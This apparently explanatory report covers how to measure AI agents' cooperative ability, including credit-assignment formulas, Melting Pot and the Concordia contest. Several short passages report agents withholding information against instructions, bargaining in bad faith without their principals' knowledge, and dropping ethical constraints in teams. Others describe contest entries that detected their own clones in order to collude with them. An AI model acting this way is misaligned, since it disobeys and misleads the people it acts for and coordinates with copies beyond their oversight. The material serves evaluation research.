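The model also has a fixed number of players, which rules out launching more copies of an agent. Each principal has exactly one agent, so the model doesn't fit a company that runs a team of agents or a family that shares one assistant. The principals can't act for themselves, so Row can't take over from its agent.

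### Telling the causes apart in practice

Later experiments make the same diagnosis without these formulas. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports on language-model agents that were told to cooperate and could help each other without giving anything up. The researchers automated the requests for information in one condition and the replies in another to find where cooperation broke down. Several highly capable models understood the objective and still withheld information. Explicit protocols doubled the performance of models that struggled to carry out the task, while the models that withheld information improved when they received a 10% share of the benefit.

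This is arguably a better way to find the cause than estimating four numbers, because it tests the effect of changing one part of the process. It also shows that the categories can be hard to tell apart. An agent that ignores an instruction to share has failed its principal, which is a failure of control, but a tester who looked only at the group's score would probably call it a failure to cooperate.

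The same confusion can arise between organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists bad-faith bargaining among the failures to expect when agents act for principals whose interests diverge. It adds that an agent may bargain in bad faith at runtime without its principal having specified this or knowing about it. The other side would think the company was hostile, when in fact the agent wasn't following the company's wishes.

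The assumption that each principal has one agent matters most for teams. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, some set in an AI consultancy and some in a software team. The teams achieved the business goals more effectively but followed the ethical specifications for the models' behaviour less closely. In the transcripts, agents working on a narrow part of the problem seemed to drop constraints that applied to the whole, and aligned agents seemed to fail to correct misaligned ones.

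It's hard to say which of the four measures fell. A client who cared only about the business goal got a better result, so there may have been no loss if the client is the principal. The models did worse by their developer's standards, but a delegation game includes the developer only if the developer counts as another principal.

The experiment also doesn't establish that perfectly aligned agents become misaligned in a group. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) acknowledges that such studies define alignment differently and that none of those it cites shows the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which builds on the work of Shen and colleagues, says only that individual alignment may not always transfer to multi-agent settings. The theorem gives a firmer reason to expect trouble, since it allows for large losses even when every agent's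 goals exactly match its principal's.

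## How can a group's result be credited to one agent?

Cooperative intelligence belongs to a single agent, but the group's welfare depends on what every agent does. An agent may score well because its partners were easy to work with, or score badly despite being capable because its partners were hopeless. To judge the agent, a tester has to separate its contribution from theirs.

An obvious way to measure an agent's contribution is to compare the result with what would have happened if another agent had taken its place, but the answer depends on the replacement. In the ten-round example, a permanent defector earned 14 points against tit-for-tat. It would have earned 10 against a second defector and 50 against an unconditional cooperator. Tit-for-tat therefore raised its partner's score by 4 points compared with a second defector, but lowered it by 36 compared with an unconditional cooperator.

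### Comparing the agent with a self-interested one

In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) compare the outcome of an agent's behaviour with the outcome a self-interested actor would have brought about in a similar circumstance. Their measure takes the other agents' behaviour into account and covers only the period and area the tester specifies. They complain that people often judge cooperation by whether they know it when they see it, and that the existing formal definitions lead to category errors, conceptual confusions and wrong conclusions.

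To find out what the self-interested actor would do, the tester treats the other agents as part of the environment. This reduces the game to a Markov decision process, a standard model of a single decision-maker whose actions change its situation and earn it rewards. The tester therefore doesn't need to find an equilibrium of the whole game.

A simplified version, which counts only the partner's points, is easy to calculate for the ten-round matches. A self-interested actor defects in every round against the defector and the unconditional cooperator. Against tit-for-tat, it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, when its partner can no longer retaliate, so it earns 32 points and its partner earns 27. The table shows how many more points each partner earned than it would have earned playing against this actor.

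| Agent | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 0 | 0 | −18 | −18 |
| **Always cooperate** | +40 | +30 | +3 | +73 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | +4 | +30 | +3 | +37 |

Tit-for-tat now has a positive score in every match. The permanent defector scores 0 in the two matches where defecting is in its own interest. Against tit-for-tat, it lowers its partner's score by 18 points and earns only 14 when it could have earned 32, so both do worse than if it had acted in its own interest.

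The tester's choice of horizon can change the scores a lot. An actor that looks only one round ahead defects in every round, even against tit-for-tat, and leaves that partner with 9 points. With that result as the baseline, tit-for-tat's contribution to a tit-for-tat partner is 21 points instead of 3.

Barnett and colleagues applied their measure to a varied pool of behaviours in several social dilemmas and in predator-prey environments where agents act over many steps. In simulations like these, a tester can look up how each agent would respond to any move. With people or language models, the tester would have to estimate those responses, and the baseline's accuracy would depend on the estimates.

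The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the costs and benefits of real-world cooperation are hard to measure, so it's often unclear whether a seemingly cooperative act benefits the actor immediately. A self-interested baseline is useful here because it gives the actor no credit for acts that do.

But this also makes the measure a poor fit for cooperative intelligence. In the Stag Hunt, joining a partner who is already going after the stag scores 0, because a self-interested actor would also join. The same would happen in all the settings that Smith and colleagues chose, where agents can achieve their own goals only through mutual gains. An agent that found every such gain would match the baseline and get no credit. The measure therefore reflects willingness to depart from self-interest more than skill at finding deals that suit everyone. The unconditional cooperator also has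 the highest total in the table, so a tester would still have to look at the agent's own score.

A less able agent makes a better baseline for measuring skill. A tester can also replace only part of an agent. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, groups running o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, reached 17% of the best possible collective performance, while groups running the smaller o3-mini reached 50% under identical instructions. The researchers couldn't tell from those totals alone whether the agents had failed to do the work or failed to help each other, so they automated one side of the communication.

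None of these comparisons includes what the agent was trying to do. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, argue that whether one person helped another depends on both the person's intention and the difference the action made. Their model of how people judge responsibility infers intentions from actions and simulates what would have happened otherwise. By that standard, it's doubtful that tit-for-tat helped the defector. The defector came out 4 points ahead, but tit-for-tat retaliated against it in nine of the ten rounds.

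### Dividing the credit among several agents

Replacing one agent at a time gives strange results when several agents' efforts overlap. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* gives the example of AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna, which all developed COVID-19 vaccines. If we consider each company separately and assume the others would have succeeded anyway, none of them seems to have achieved much, even though the vaccines were valuable. The method gives too much credit when two robots are both needed to catch a mammoth. Removing either robot loses the whole catch, so each gets credit for a whole mammoth, and the total credit is twice what they caught.

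The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids both results. It imagines the agents joining the group one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages this over every possible order:

credit of agent *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(agents before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(agents before *i*)]

Here *v* is the welfare that a given set of agents can produce. Suppose three robots hunt a mammoth worth 12. Robot A has the only spear. Robots B and C can each drive the mammoth towards A, and one driver is enough.

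| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **8** | **2** | **2** |

If we credited each robot with what the group loses without it, A would get all 12 and the drivers nothing, although A can't catch anything without a driver. The Shapley value gives each driver 2. Its credits add up to what the whole group produced, agents that make the same difference to every group get the same credit, and an agent that never adds anything gets none. If we also require that an agent's credits from two separate tasks add up to its credit for both together, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all these conditions.

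However, A gets four times as much credit as B only because it has the spear. If B had the spear, B would get 8. The Shapley value measures how much a group depends on an agent in a particular role, so to measure ability, a tester has to rotate the agents through the roles.

It also requires a baseline. The prisoner's dilemma needs two players, so the tester has to choose a default move for any agent that hasn't yet joined. Suppose Row cooperates and Column defects, for a total of 5. If the default is to defect, Row's credit is 3 and Column's is 0. If the default is to cooperate, Row's credit is 0 and Column's is −1. Row therefore appears to have helped under the first default, but only to have done no harm under the second. In both cases, the credits add up to the difference between the actual total and the total when both players make the default move.

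Each extra agent also doubles the number of possible groups, so in practice testers would have to sample some of the orders in which agents could join and average over those.

Sometimes the tester has no scores to divide. For this case, *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes Intended Cooperation Values, which apply the Shapley idea to agents' policies (the probabilities with which they choose each action). The method estimates how one agent's action affects the uncertainty of its teammates' decisions and how well their preferences align. The rationale is that intelligent agents tend to seek advantages useful for almost any task, and that their policies reflect whether they have them. The values may show who influenced whom, but influence on a teammate's choices is only indirect evidence that the teammate benefited.

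### Inferring how much an agent cares about others

A tester could instead ignore the group's result and ask how much weight an agent gives to others' payoffs in its choices. Psychologists call this social value orientation, a preference for how to divide resources between oneself and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) distinguishes four orientations: some people maximise their own success, competitive people maximise their lead over others, prosocial people maximise collective welfare, and altruistic people maximise others' benefit.

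A single choice can put a bound on this weight. Suppose an agent values its partner's points at *w* times its own, plays the prisoner's dilemma once and expects its partner to cooperate. Cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to the agent and defecting is worth 5, so it cooperates only if *w* is at least 2/3, which matches the figure from the selfishness level. The tester can narrow the range by repeating the test with different payoffs.

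Wilko Schwarting and colleagues did something similar with drivers in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019). They assumed that drivers choose the best response to one another, and used this assumption to estimate how selfish or altruistic each driver was. Including these estimates reduced the error in predicting drivers' behaviour by 25% in highway merging and unprotected left turns. According to TU Delft's *Predicting people’s driving personality*, Alyssa Pierson, one of the study's authors, thinks that estimating how selfish or altruistic people are from their observed motion, instead of in a laboratory, will be important far beyond driving.

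These inferences assume the agent understands the game, since an agent that overlooks the gain from defecting will seem to care about its partner. The tester also has to know what the agent expects to happen next. Over many rounds against tit-for-tat, even an agent with a *w* of 0 does best by cooperating in nearly all of them, so the tester can learn almost nothing about *w* from those moves.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, worked in the other direction. They gave artificial agents an orientation and observed the results. They describe a division of rewards as an angle:

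*θ* = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who exploits its partner has an angle of 0°, a player in a mutually cooperating pair has 45°, and a player who is exploited has 90°. Each agent has a target angle and tries to maximise:

own reward − *w* × |target angle − actual angle|

In this formula *w* sets how strongly the agent cares about reaching its target.

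The angle describes how the players divided the rewards, not how much there was to divide, so mutual defection also gives 45°. The angle also depends on the partner. Over ten rounds, the permanent defector has an angle of 0° against the unconditional cooperator, about 33° against tit-for-tat and 45° against another defector, even though it always defects. A tester therefore can't infer an agent's motive directly from the split.

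McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five from them to play two games. HarvestPatch is a variant of the apple game with the apples in separate patches. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. The table gives the average total reward, with equality in brackets (1 is perfect equality).

| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
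|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° (prosocial) | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Varied, with an average of 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The prosocial agents in Cleanup had a motive most people would approve of, but they produced almost nothing. One likely reason is that equal shares meet a target of 45° whether the shares are large or small. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to them, because the researchers chose the *w* that worked best for altruists.

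The altruists all wanted the others to get the apples, but somebody had to collect them. Most of the agents did the work that kept the apples growing, while a few specialised in taking the rewards, against their own preferences. A population made up entirely of altruists therefore had some of the most unequal results.

Orientation did help to predict what individual agents would do. The researchers examined one varied population for each game and found that agents with higher targets left more of the last apples in their patches and kept further from their neighbours. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and set off for the river while there were still apples to pick. Social value orientation can therefore be used to predict which members of a group are likely to contribute, but not whether they can organise themselves into a group that does well, an ability that is a large part of cooperative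 intelligence.

### Changing the agent's share of the population

Smith and colleagues test ability more directly by varying how many members of a population are copies of the focal agent, the one under evaluation. The other members are background agents, whose strategy the tester chooses. Copies of the focal agent form the majority in resident mode, while in visitor mode the focal agent joins an established majority of background agents.

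The idea comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a common strategy can survive the arrival of a few players who behave differently. Smith and colleagues want an agent's pattern of cooperation to resist uncooperative strategies, remain stable where possible, and change only when a better pattern is available.

The familiar strategies show how much the mix matters. Suppose five agents each play ten rounds against each of the other four.

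| Majority of four | Minority of one | Points for each member of the majority | Points for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always defect | 99 | 56 |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 90 | 200 |
| Always defect | Tit-for-tat | 44 | 36 |

Tit-for-tat residents resist the defector, which earns little more than half as much as each of them. Unconditional cooperators each earn only 9 points less than the tit-for-tat players, but the defector among them earns 200, a strong incentive to copy it. Resident mode reveals this weakness when the minority is uncooperative, and tests whether the focal agent's own cooperation remains stable when the minority is cooperative.

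Visitor mode tests whether an agent can recognise and adapt to other agents' conventions. If everyone in a population has settled on Stravinsky in the concert game, an agent that has learned to choose Bach gets 0 from every meeting until it switches, however willing it is to cooperate. Smith and colleagues use a cooperative majority for this test because fitting in with defectors wouldn't demonstrate much.

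Neither mode is enough alone. An agent might cooperate in the first round and then copy what most of the others did in the previous round. Among cooperators, it would be an ideal visitor. As a resident with one defector present, it would see three of its four companions cooperate in every round, so it would keep cooperating and the defector would exploit it indefinitely.

Smith and colleagues modelled their background strategies on common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. They score a scenario by the proportion of all its agents that play cooperative strategies. In visitor mode, most of those agents belong to the background, so a single score is weak evidence about the visitor. Comparing different visitors in the same place, with the same background strategy, is more informative because only the visitor changes. This again compares the result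 with what would have happened otherwise, but the baseline is other real agents instead of an imaginary selfish one.

### Why self-play misleads

The easiest way to fill a game with players is self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same agent. In the tournament above, each player earns 120 points whether all five play tit-for-tat or all five cooperate unconditionally. Self-play can't distinguish the two strategies because no player in either group ever defects.

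Self-play also hides a dependence on private conventions. In the concert game, copies that always choose Bach get the highest possible total, and a tester can't tell from that score that they get nothing with strangers who choose Stravinsky. The Hanabi programs that played almost perfectly with their own copies had the same weakness. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* points out that in a mixed-motive setting, an agent that can't adapt to new partners misses chances to cooperate that would have benefited both sides.

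Training among similar agents may produce the problem. McKee and colleagues argue that self-play and fixed training groups expose agents to too narrow a range of behaviour. In their experiments, the median reward was higher in populations with varied orientations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). They interpret this as a sign that the agents in varied populations had learned more general strategies. This evidence is rather indirect because the agents earned these rewards within the populations they had trained in, not with unfamiliar agents.

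Language models may have a further reason to behave differently with their own copies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites a preprint titled "Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own? Similarity Signals Can Induce Cooperation". If a model cooperates because its partner resembles it, a good result in self-play won't carry over to a partner that doesn't. Self-play is still a fair test of how copies of a model behave with each other, and copies of a widely used model may well meet often.

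## How is an agent tested across many situations and partners?

A tester who has scored an agent in one game, with one set of partners, still needs a rule for combining that score with others. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence provides one for an agent on its own:

intelligence of agent *π* = sum over all environments *μ* of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024.

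This saves the tester from having to decide, for example, whether mazes should count more than markets. But a practical test can only approximate the formula, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Program lengths also depend on the programming language.

Other agents have hardly any influence on the total. The sum includes social situations, because a partner counts as part of the environment, but a world containing a partner worth bargaining with needs a long program and so gets a tiny weight. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo consider it virtually impossible to get social behaviour by generating environments at random from such a definition, so they specify the other agents separately.

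### Weighting the partners

In schematic form, the extended sum looks like this:

score of agent *π* = sum over environments *μ* of *w*(*μ*) × [sum over line-ups *l* of *w*(*l*) × *V*(*π*, *μ*, *l*)]

A line-up is a list of the co-players that fill the other places in the environment. To use the formula, the tester has to choose both sets of weights and decide what *V* measures. *V* could be the agent's own payoff, the group's normalised score or the agent's contribution relative to a baseline.

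Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use the agent's own average reward because, in their view, an agent that is very sociable but performs poorly isn't socially intelligent. They add a third set of weights for the positions an agent can occupy, such as predator or prey in a chase. As a shortcut, they suggest giving each kind of co-player a weight and multiplying these to get the weight of a line-up. If permanent defectors have a weight of 1/3, a line-up of two has a weight of 1/9.

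The weights given to different partners can decide which agent comes first. In the ten-round example, the permanent defector had the highest own total only because one of its three partners was an unconditional cooperator. Without that partner, tit-for-tat leads with 39, followed by always cooperate with 30 and always defect with 24. If the other two partners share the remaining weight equally, the defector leads whenever the unconditional cooperator has more than 3/11 of the weight, or about 27%.

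The weights on environments can also change which strategy leads. Suppose the tester keeps only the defector and tit-for-tat as partners, but adds a version of the game that lasts a single round. A defector gets 6 points in total from its two single-round matches, and the other two strategies get 3 each. In the ten-round version, the points per round, added over both matches, are 2.4 for the defector, 3.9 for tit-for-tat and 3 for the unconditional cooperator. The defector takes the lead again once the single-round game has more than a third of the weight. Weighting by simplicity would probably have this effect, since a game without repetition should need a slightly shorter program, and a difference of one bit would give it two-thirds of the weight.

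A tester who can't run every combination of situation and partners has to sample them. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo keep the probability of sampling a case separate from its weight, which reflects how much the case matters. A tester might often run a case of little importance because it is especially informative, and then give its result a low weight.

### What makes a test social

Putting several agents in an environment doesn't make it a social test. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents that each solve their own copy of a maze and then both receive the average of their rewards. Each agent's reward depends on how the other does, but neither can respond to the other or influence its moves.

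To detect this, they measure how much an agent's actions (action dependency) and average reward (reward dependency) change when its co-players change. They also calculate the correlation between the rewards of players in different positions. A correlation of −1 means the players' interests are completely opposed, and 1 means their rewards rise and fall together. The table applies these measures to the ten-round matches by counting the pairs of partners for which the agent's moves or rewards differ.

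| Agent | Action dependency | Reward dependency | Correlation with partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 2/3 | −1 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat makes different moves against the defector than against the other two partners, so its moves differ in two of the three pairs of partners. The permanent defector always makes the same moves, but it earns 10, 50 or 14 points depending on the partner.

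Based on the correlations between players' scores, a tester would classify the same game as pure competition when the defector or the unconditional cooperator plays it, and as pure cooperation when tit-for-tat does. For every 4 extra points the defector gets from a match, its partner gets 1 fewer, while tit-for-tat and its partners do well or badly together. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo prove that the correlation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be as low as −1 or as high as 1, depending on the strategies, so a tester can't tell how competitive a test is from its payoff table alone.

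A useful test must also tell agents apart, so it can't rely only on partners that never defect. Ideally, the results rank agents consistently. That fails if agent A does better than agent B when they meet, B does better than C, and C does better than A.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo want agents to benefit from anticipating what others will do. They compare the reward an agent earns against a purposeful opponent with what it earns against one that moves at random. They also check whether two team-mates earn more together than each would with a random partner.

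Their remaining requirements apply to tests of any ability. Rewards and weights must have limits, or one environment could dominate the overall result. The situations must be varied enough that a specialised trick won't succeed, but they mustn't depend heavily on unrelated skills. The result should be close to what the tester would get by running every case, without taking too long to obtain. If repeated tests give widely varying results, the tester needs more episodes. If the results are consistently too high or too low, the tester has to change how they sample the cases.

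Familiar games do poorly by these standards. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, and a player who chooses at random has the same expected score against every opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, some simple strategies can hold an agent to a bad result whatever it does. In a chase on a four-by-four grid, where three predators have six moves to catch their prey, the prey can't escape once the predators coordinate adequately, so the game can't measure differences in ability above that level.

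Choosing the partners is also circular, because a demanding social test needs co-players with some social intelligence, and identifying them requires a social test. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe a proposal to do this in stages, giving the agents that perform best at each stage more weight as partners in the next. They doubt that it leads easily to a usable test. The process could also favour exploitation if agents were scored only on their own points. In the ten-round example, the permanent defector would be the first to gain weight as a partner.

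### Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a large test suite for agents that learn by trial and error. DeepMind researchers released it in 2021 and followed it with Melting Pot 2.0 in 2022. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a package with over 50 substrates and more than 250 test scenarios. A substrate is the rules and dynamics of a test environment, without the agents. In Melting Pot, it includes the map, objects and physics of a two-dimensional world. A scenario combines a substrate with a fixed background population and sets the share of player places that go to the focal agents, which are the ones being tested.

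Separating the rules from the players lets developers train agents in a substrate and then test them there with unfamiliar players. It also adds variety with little extra work, because one substrate can support several scenarios. The scenarios cover behaviour such as reciprocation, deception, trust and stubbornness.

The score for a scenario is the average reward per focal agent, on a scale set by earlier agents:

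normalised score = (focal agents' average − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

An agent scores 0 if it matches the worst baseline and 1 if it matches the best, and it can score above 1 or below 0. The score also depends on the gap between the baselines. If the worst and best baselines got rewards of 10 and 12, an agent that gets 15 scores 2.5. If they got 10 and 50, the same reward scores 0.125. When the tester averages these scores, scenarios with close baselines can therefore have a large influence on the result.

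The score doesn't count the background agents' rewards, so a visitor that exploits a trusting background population scores higher for it, unless the co-players retaliate or the group's collapse hurts the visitor too. Only the choice of scenarios can prevent the test from rewarding exploitation.

Twenty-three teams took part in the Melting Pot contest, whose organisers published their report in 2024. In the final phase, each team could submit up to three entries, which the organisers ran on 51 scenarios they had kept back. Most entries played each scenario 80 times, and eight weaker ones played it 20 times. The average normalised score across 26 entries was about 1.2, so a typical entry did better than the best earlier baseline. However, the organisers reported that the winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular substrates (the contest's game environments), so its win isn't much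 evidence that it could cope with new ones.

### Which abilities produced the scores?

Tešić and colleagues reanalysed the contest to find out what the high scorers were good at. They used measurement layouts, statistical models that infer an agent's abilities from its scores on tasks with known demands. The contest's organisers had labelled which of 16 things each scenario required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention.

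Some labels always appeared together, so no analysis could separate their effects. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism formed one such group, and teaching and sanctioning formed another. After removing the duplicates, Tešić and colleagues kept only the seven demands that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder.

They then estimated seven abilities for each entry, together with a base chance, which represents how well it does when a demand is absent. Each is a probability between 0 and 1. The model multiplies seven numbers, one for each demand:

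expected score = product over the seven demands of (the entry's ability if the scenario has that demand, or its base chance if not)

Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95, an ability of 0.6 at following conventions and 0.8 at reciprocity. In a scenario that demands both and nothing else on the list, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.37. In a scenario that demands none of the listed abilities, it is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. Because the model multiplies these values, strength in one ability can't make up for the lack of another. The statistical procedure works backwards from an entry's actual scores to find the abilities and base chance that best explain them.

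High-scoring entries had significantly higher base chances. But some low-scoring entries had more ability than some high-scoring ones in following conventions, reciprocity and scenarios with prosocial newcomers. The estimates for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure hardly differed between entries. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit. This could apply to the winner, which used a hard-coded policy, and to several teams that trained their agents.

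The explanation is plausible, but the labels only weakly support it. Besides the duplicates, Tešić and colleagues left out six of the original demands because they weren't associated with lower scores. A scenario with none of the seven remaining demands might still require a kind of cooperation that one of those six labels described. An entry that was good at it would then appear to have a high base chance instead of a cooperative ability. Tešić and colleagues suggest that demands associated with higher scores may also represent important abilities, but they had too little data to explore this.

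The model also leaves out the substrates, even though an agent may do well at reciprocity in one world and badly in another. Its predictions were more accurate than guessing the average score for most entries, but they were poor for several. Tešić and colleagues drew profiles only for entries that passed a threshold. They tested the predictions on a fifth of the data. If they chose that fifth at random, nearly all the scenarios would appear in both the test data and the rest, because most entries had 16 averaged results for every scenario. Accurate predictions would then be weak evidence that the model can predict scores in new scenarios.

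### From grid worlds to conversation

The Concordia Contest, held in 2024 in connection with the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, applied the same approach to language models. Concordia is a text simulation in which agents describe what they want to do and a program called the game master uses a language model to decide what happens. Smith and colleagues used five substrates and listed in advance the skills they expected each to require.

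| Substrate | Situation | Expected skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different tastes choose pubs, some of which close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
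| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose each day between striking for higher wages and earning their pay | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and their elders need their own villagers' support | Negotiation, persuasion |

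A total of 197 people took part, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model that Google released in mid-2024. The teams wrote only the surrounding code, known as scaffolding, which can store memories, do calculations and decide what to ask the model. Using the same model kept teams with more money from buying a better one. It also means that differences between entries reflect the scaffolding, while the general level of the scores depends heavily on Gemma.

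The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-back scenarios. These changed the time, place, number of players and co-players, but used the same five substrates. An agent could therefore face an unfamiliar haggling session, but not an entirely new kind of problem. Even so, several participants reported much lower scores on the held-back scenarios than in development. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the results may reflect overfitting to the public scenarios rather than a limit on what language models can do.

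Smith and colleagues describe the scoring in two ways. Their protocol counts the share of cooperative agents in a scenario, but in their account of the contest, a language model gave each agent points for the outcome, and the ranking depended on individual returns. The two methods should agree if agents can do well only by cooperating. They say that defecting brought short-term gains but typically lowered both the group's welfare and the defector's own results. But they deliberately included some uncooperative populations and opportunities to exploit irrational players, where a high individual score needn't come from cooperation.

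### What the Concordia scores mean

The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the theoretical minimum and maximum for each scenario. Scenario averages varied widely, with one close to 0.9.

A score of 0.426 reflects the points agents earned, not how often they cooperated, and even a perfect player may be unable to reach 1. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent can earn from 0 to 50 points. If the scale comes from the rules alone, two agents that always cooperate score 0.6 each, and the best possible reply to an agent that always defects scores only 0.2. Judging how much an average score could improve requires knowing the best result available with the co-players in each scenario.

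Comparing agents with a baseline agent avoids this difficulty. Smith and colleagues estimated how each entry differed from a baseline called the "rational agent", adjusting for scenario difficulty. Only five entries did significantly better than the baseline. Most of the others did about as well or significantly worse, so months of work on the scaffolding often brought no clear improvement.

The average agent's expected performance was between 10 and 20 percentage points lower for each of these scenario tags: persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination. Smith and colleagues assigned the tags before the contest, so they couldn't have chosen them to fit the results.

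With only five substrates, though, it's hard to separate a skill from the situation that required it. In the published list, coordination, hidden information and social networks appear only in Pub Coordination, and following conventions appears only in Reality Show. Persuasion appears in every substrate except Haggling. If haggling over fruit was easy for some other reason, such as only having to agree on a single number, persuasion would look harder than it is.

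Smith and colleagues also used measurement layouts to infer ability profiles. The best entries differed from the rational agent mainly in persuasion, and the lowest-scoring entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The profiles cover only entries whose scores the model could predict reasonably well. For some entries, every prediction method did worse than guessing the average.

Several problems had little to do with strategy. Agents got distracted from their task, and participants often found that an agent's actions didn't match what it had said. In a test based on promises and bargains, this looks like bad faith, although the agent may just have lost track of its plan.

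Two teams tried to exploit resident mode, in which copies of the focal agent form the majority. One entry tried to detect its own clones and cooperate with them. Another, called Sherlock, looked for likely colluders and changed strategy depending on whether it found any. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 in the recalculated ratings, but the tactic could be more effective with a model that recognises its own style better.

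All these figures describe what teams achieved with one small model from 2024. Far more capable models have appeared since, so the figures don't show the limit of what language-model agents can do. Smith and colleagues published the contest's software and the entries' code, so researchers can run the same agents with a newer model and see how much of the weakness came from Gemma. A higher average would need careful interpretation, because the scenarios are now public and the newer model may have seen them in training.

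### Turning scores into a ranking

An average is the simplest way to rank agents across scenarios, but a few scenarios with large differences can dominate it. Elo ratings, originally devised for chess, depend on wins instead. An agent's rating rises when it beats another and rises more if the other had a higher rating. On the usual scale, the expected result for agent A against agent B is:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

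In the recalculated results of the contest's evaluation phase, the top entry, MegaMind, had a rating of 1,588 and the runner-up had 1,577. Under the rating formula, MegaMind's expected result is about 52% against the runner-up and about 65% against the rational agent, which came 16th with a rating of 1,477.

Smith and colleagues preferred Elo because the random settings in each substrate made raw scores hard to compare. They acknowledge that the ratings are sensitive to noise, particularly when agents are close together, and some participants complained that Elo didn't always match their idea of cooperation. Elo also can't represent a cycle, as these three invented agents show:

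| Agent | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

X beats Y in two of the three scenarios, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two. By average score, X comes first and Z comes last, even though Z usually beats X.

Voting rules were designed for this kind of conflict. Each scenario acts as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores. Smith and colleagues applied three such rules:

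- Copeland's method gives an agent a point for every other agent it beats in a majority of scenarios, and half a point for a tie.
- Ranked pairs accepts the majority results in order of size, starting with the largest, and skips any that would complete a cycle.
- Iterative maximal lotteries finds a set of agents, with a probability for each, such that no other choice would be expected to win a majority against a random draw from the set. It places those agents at the top, removes them and repeats the process.

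In the example, Copeland's method gives each agent one point, and a maximal lottery gives each a one-in-three chance. Both methods produce a tie, although X clearly wins by average score. Voting doesn't remove the need to weight the scenarios, however. If the designers add a close copy of scenario 3, Z gets 1.5 points under Copeland's method, X gets 1 and Y gets 0.5. Z now comes first because the designers tested the same thing twice, while X still leads by average score.

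The methods produced broadly similar rankings at the top and bottom of the Concordia field, but not in the middle. An entry called cgcal, which tried to find common ground between the other agents while still considering its own profit, came fourth by Elo, second by Copeland's method and eighth by ranked pairs. An experimental method that counted every run as a separate vote placed it thirteenth.

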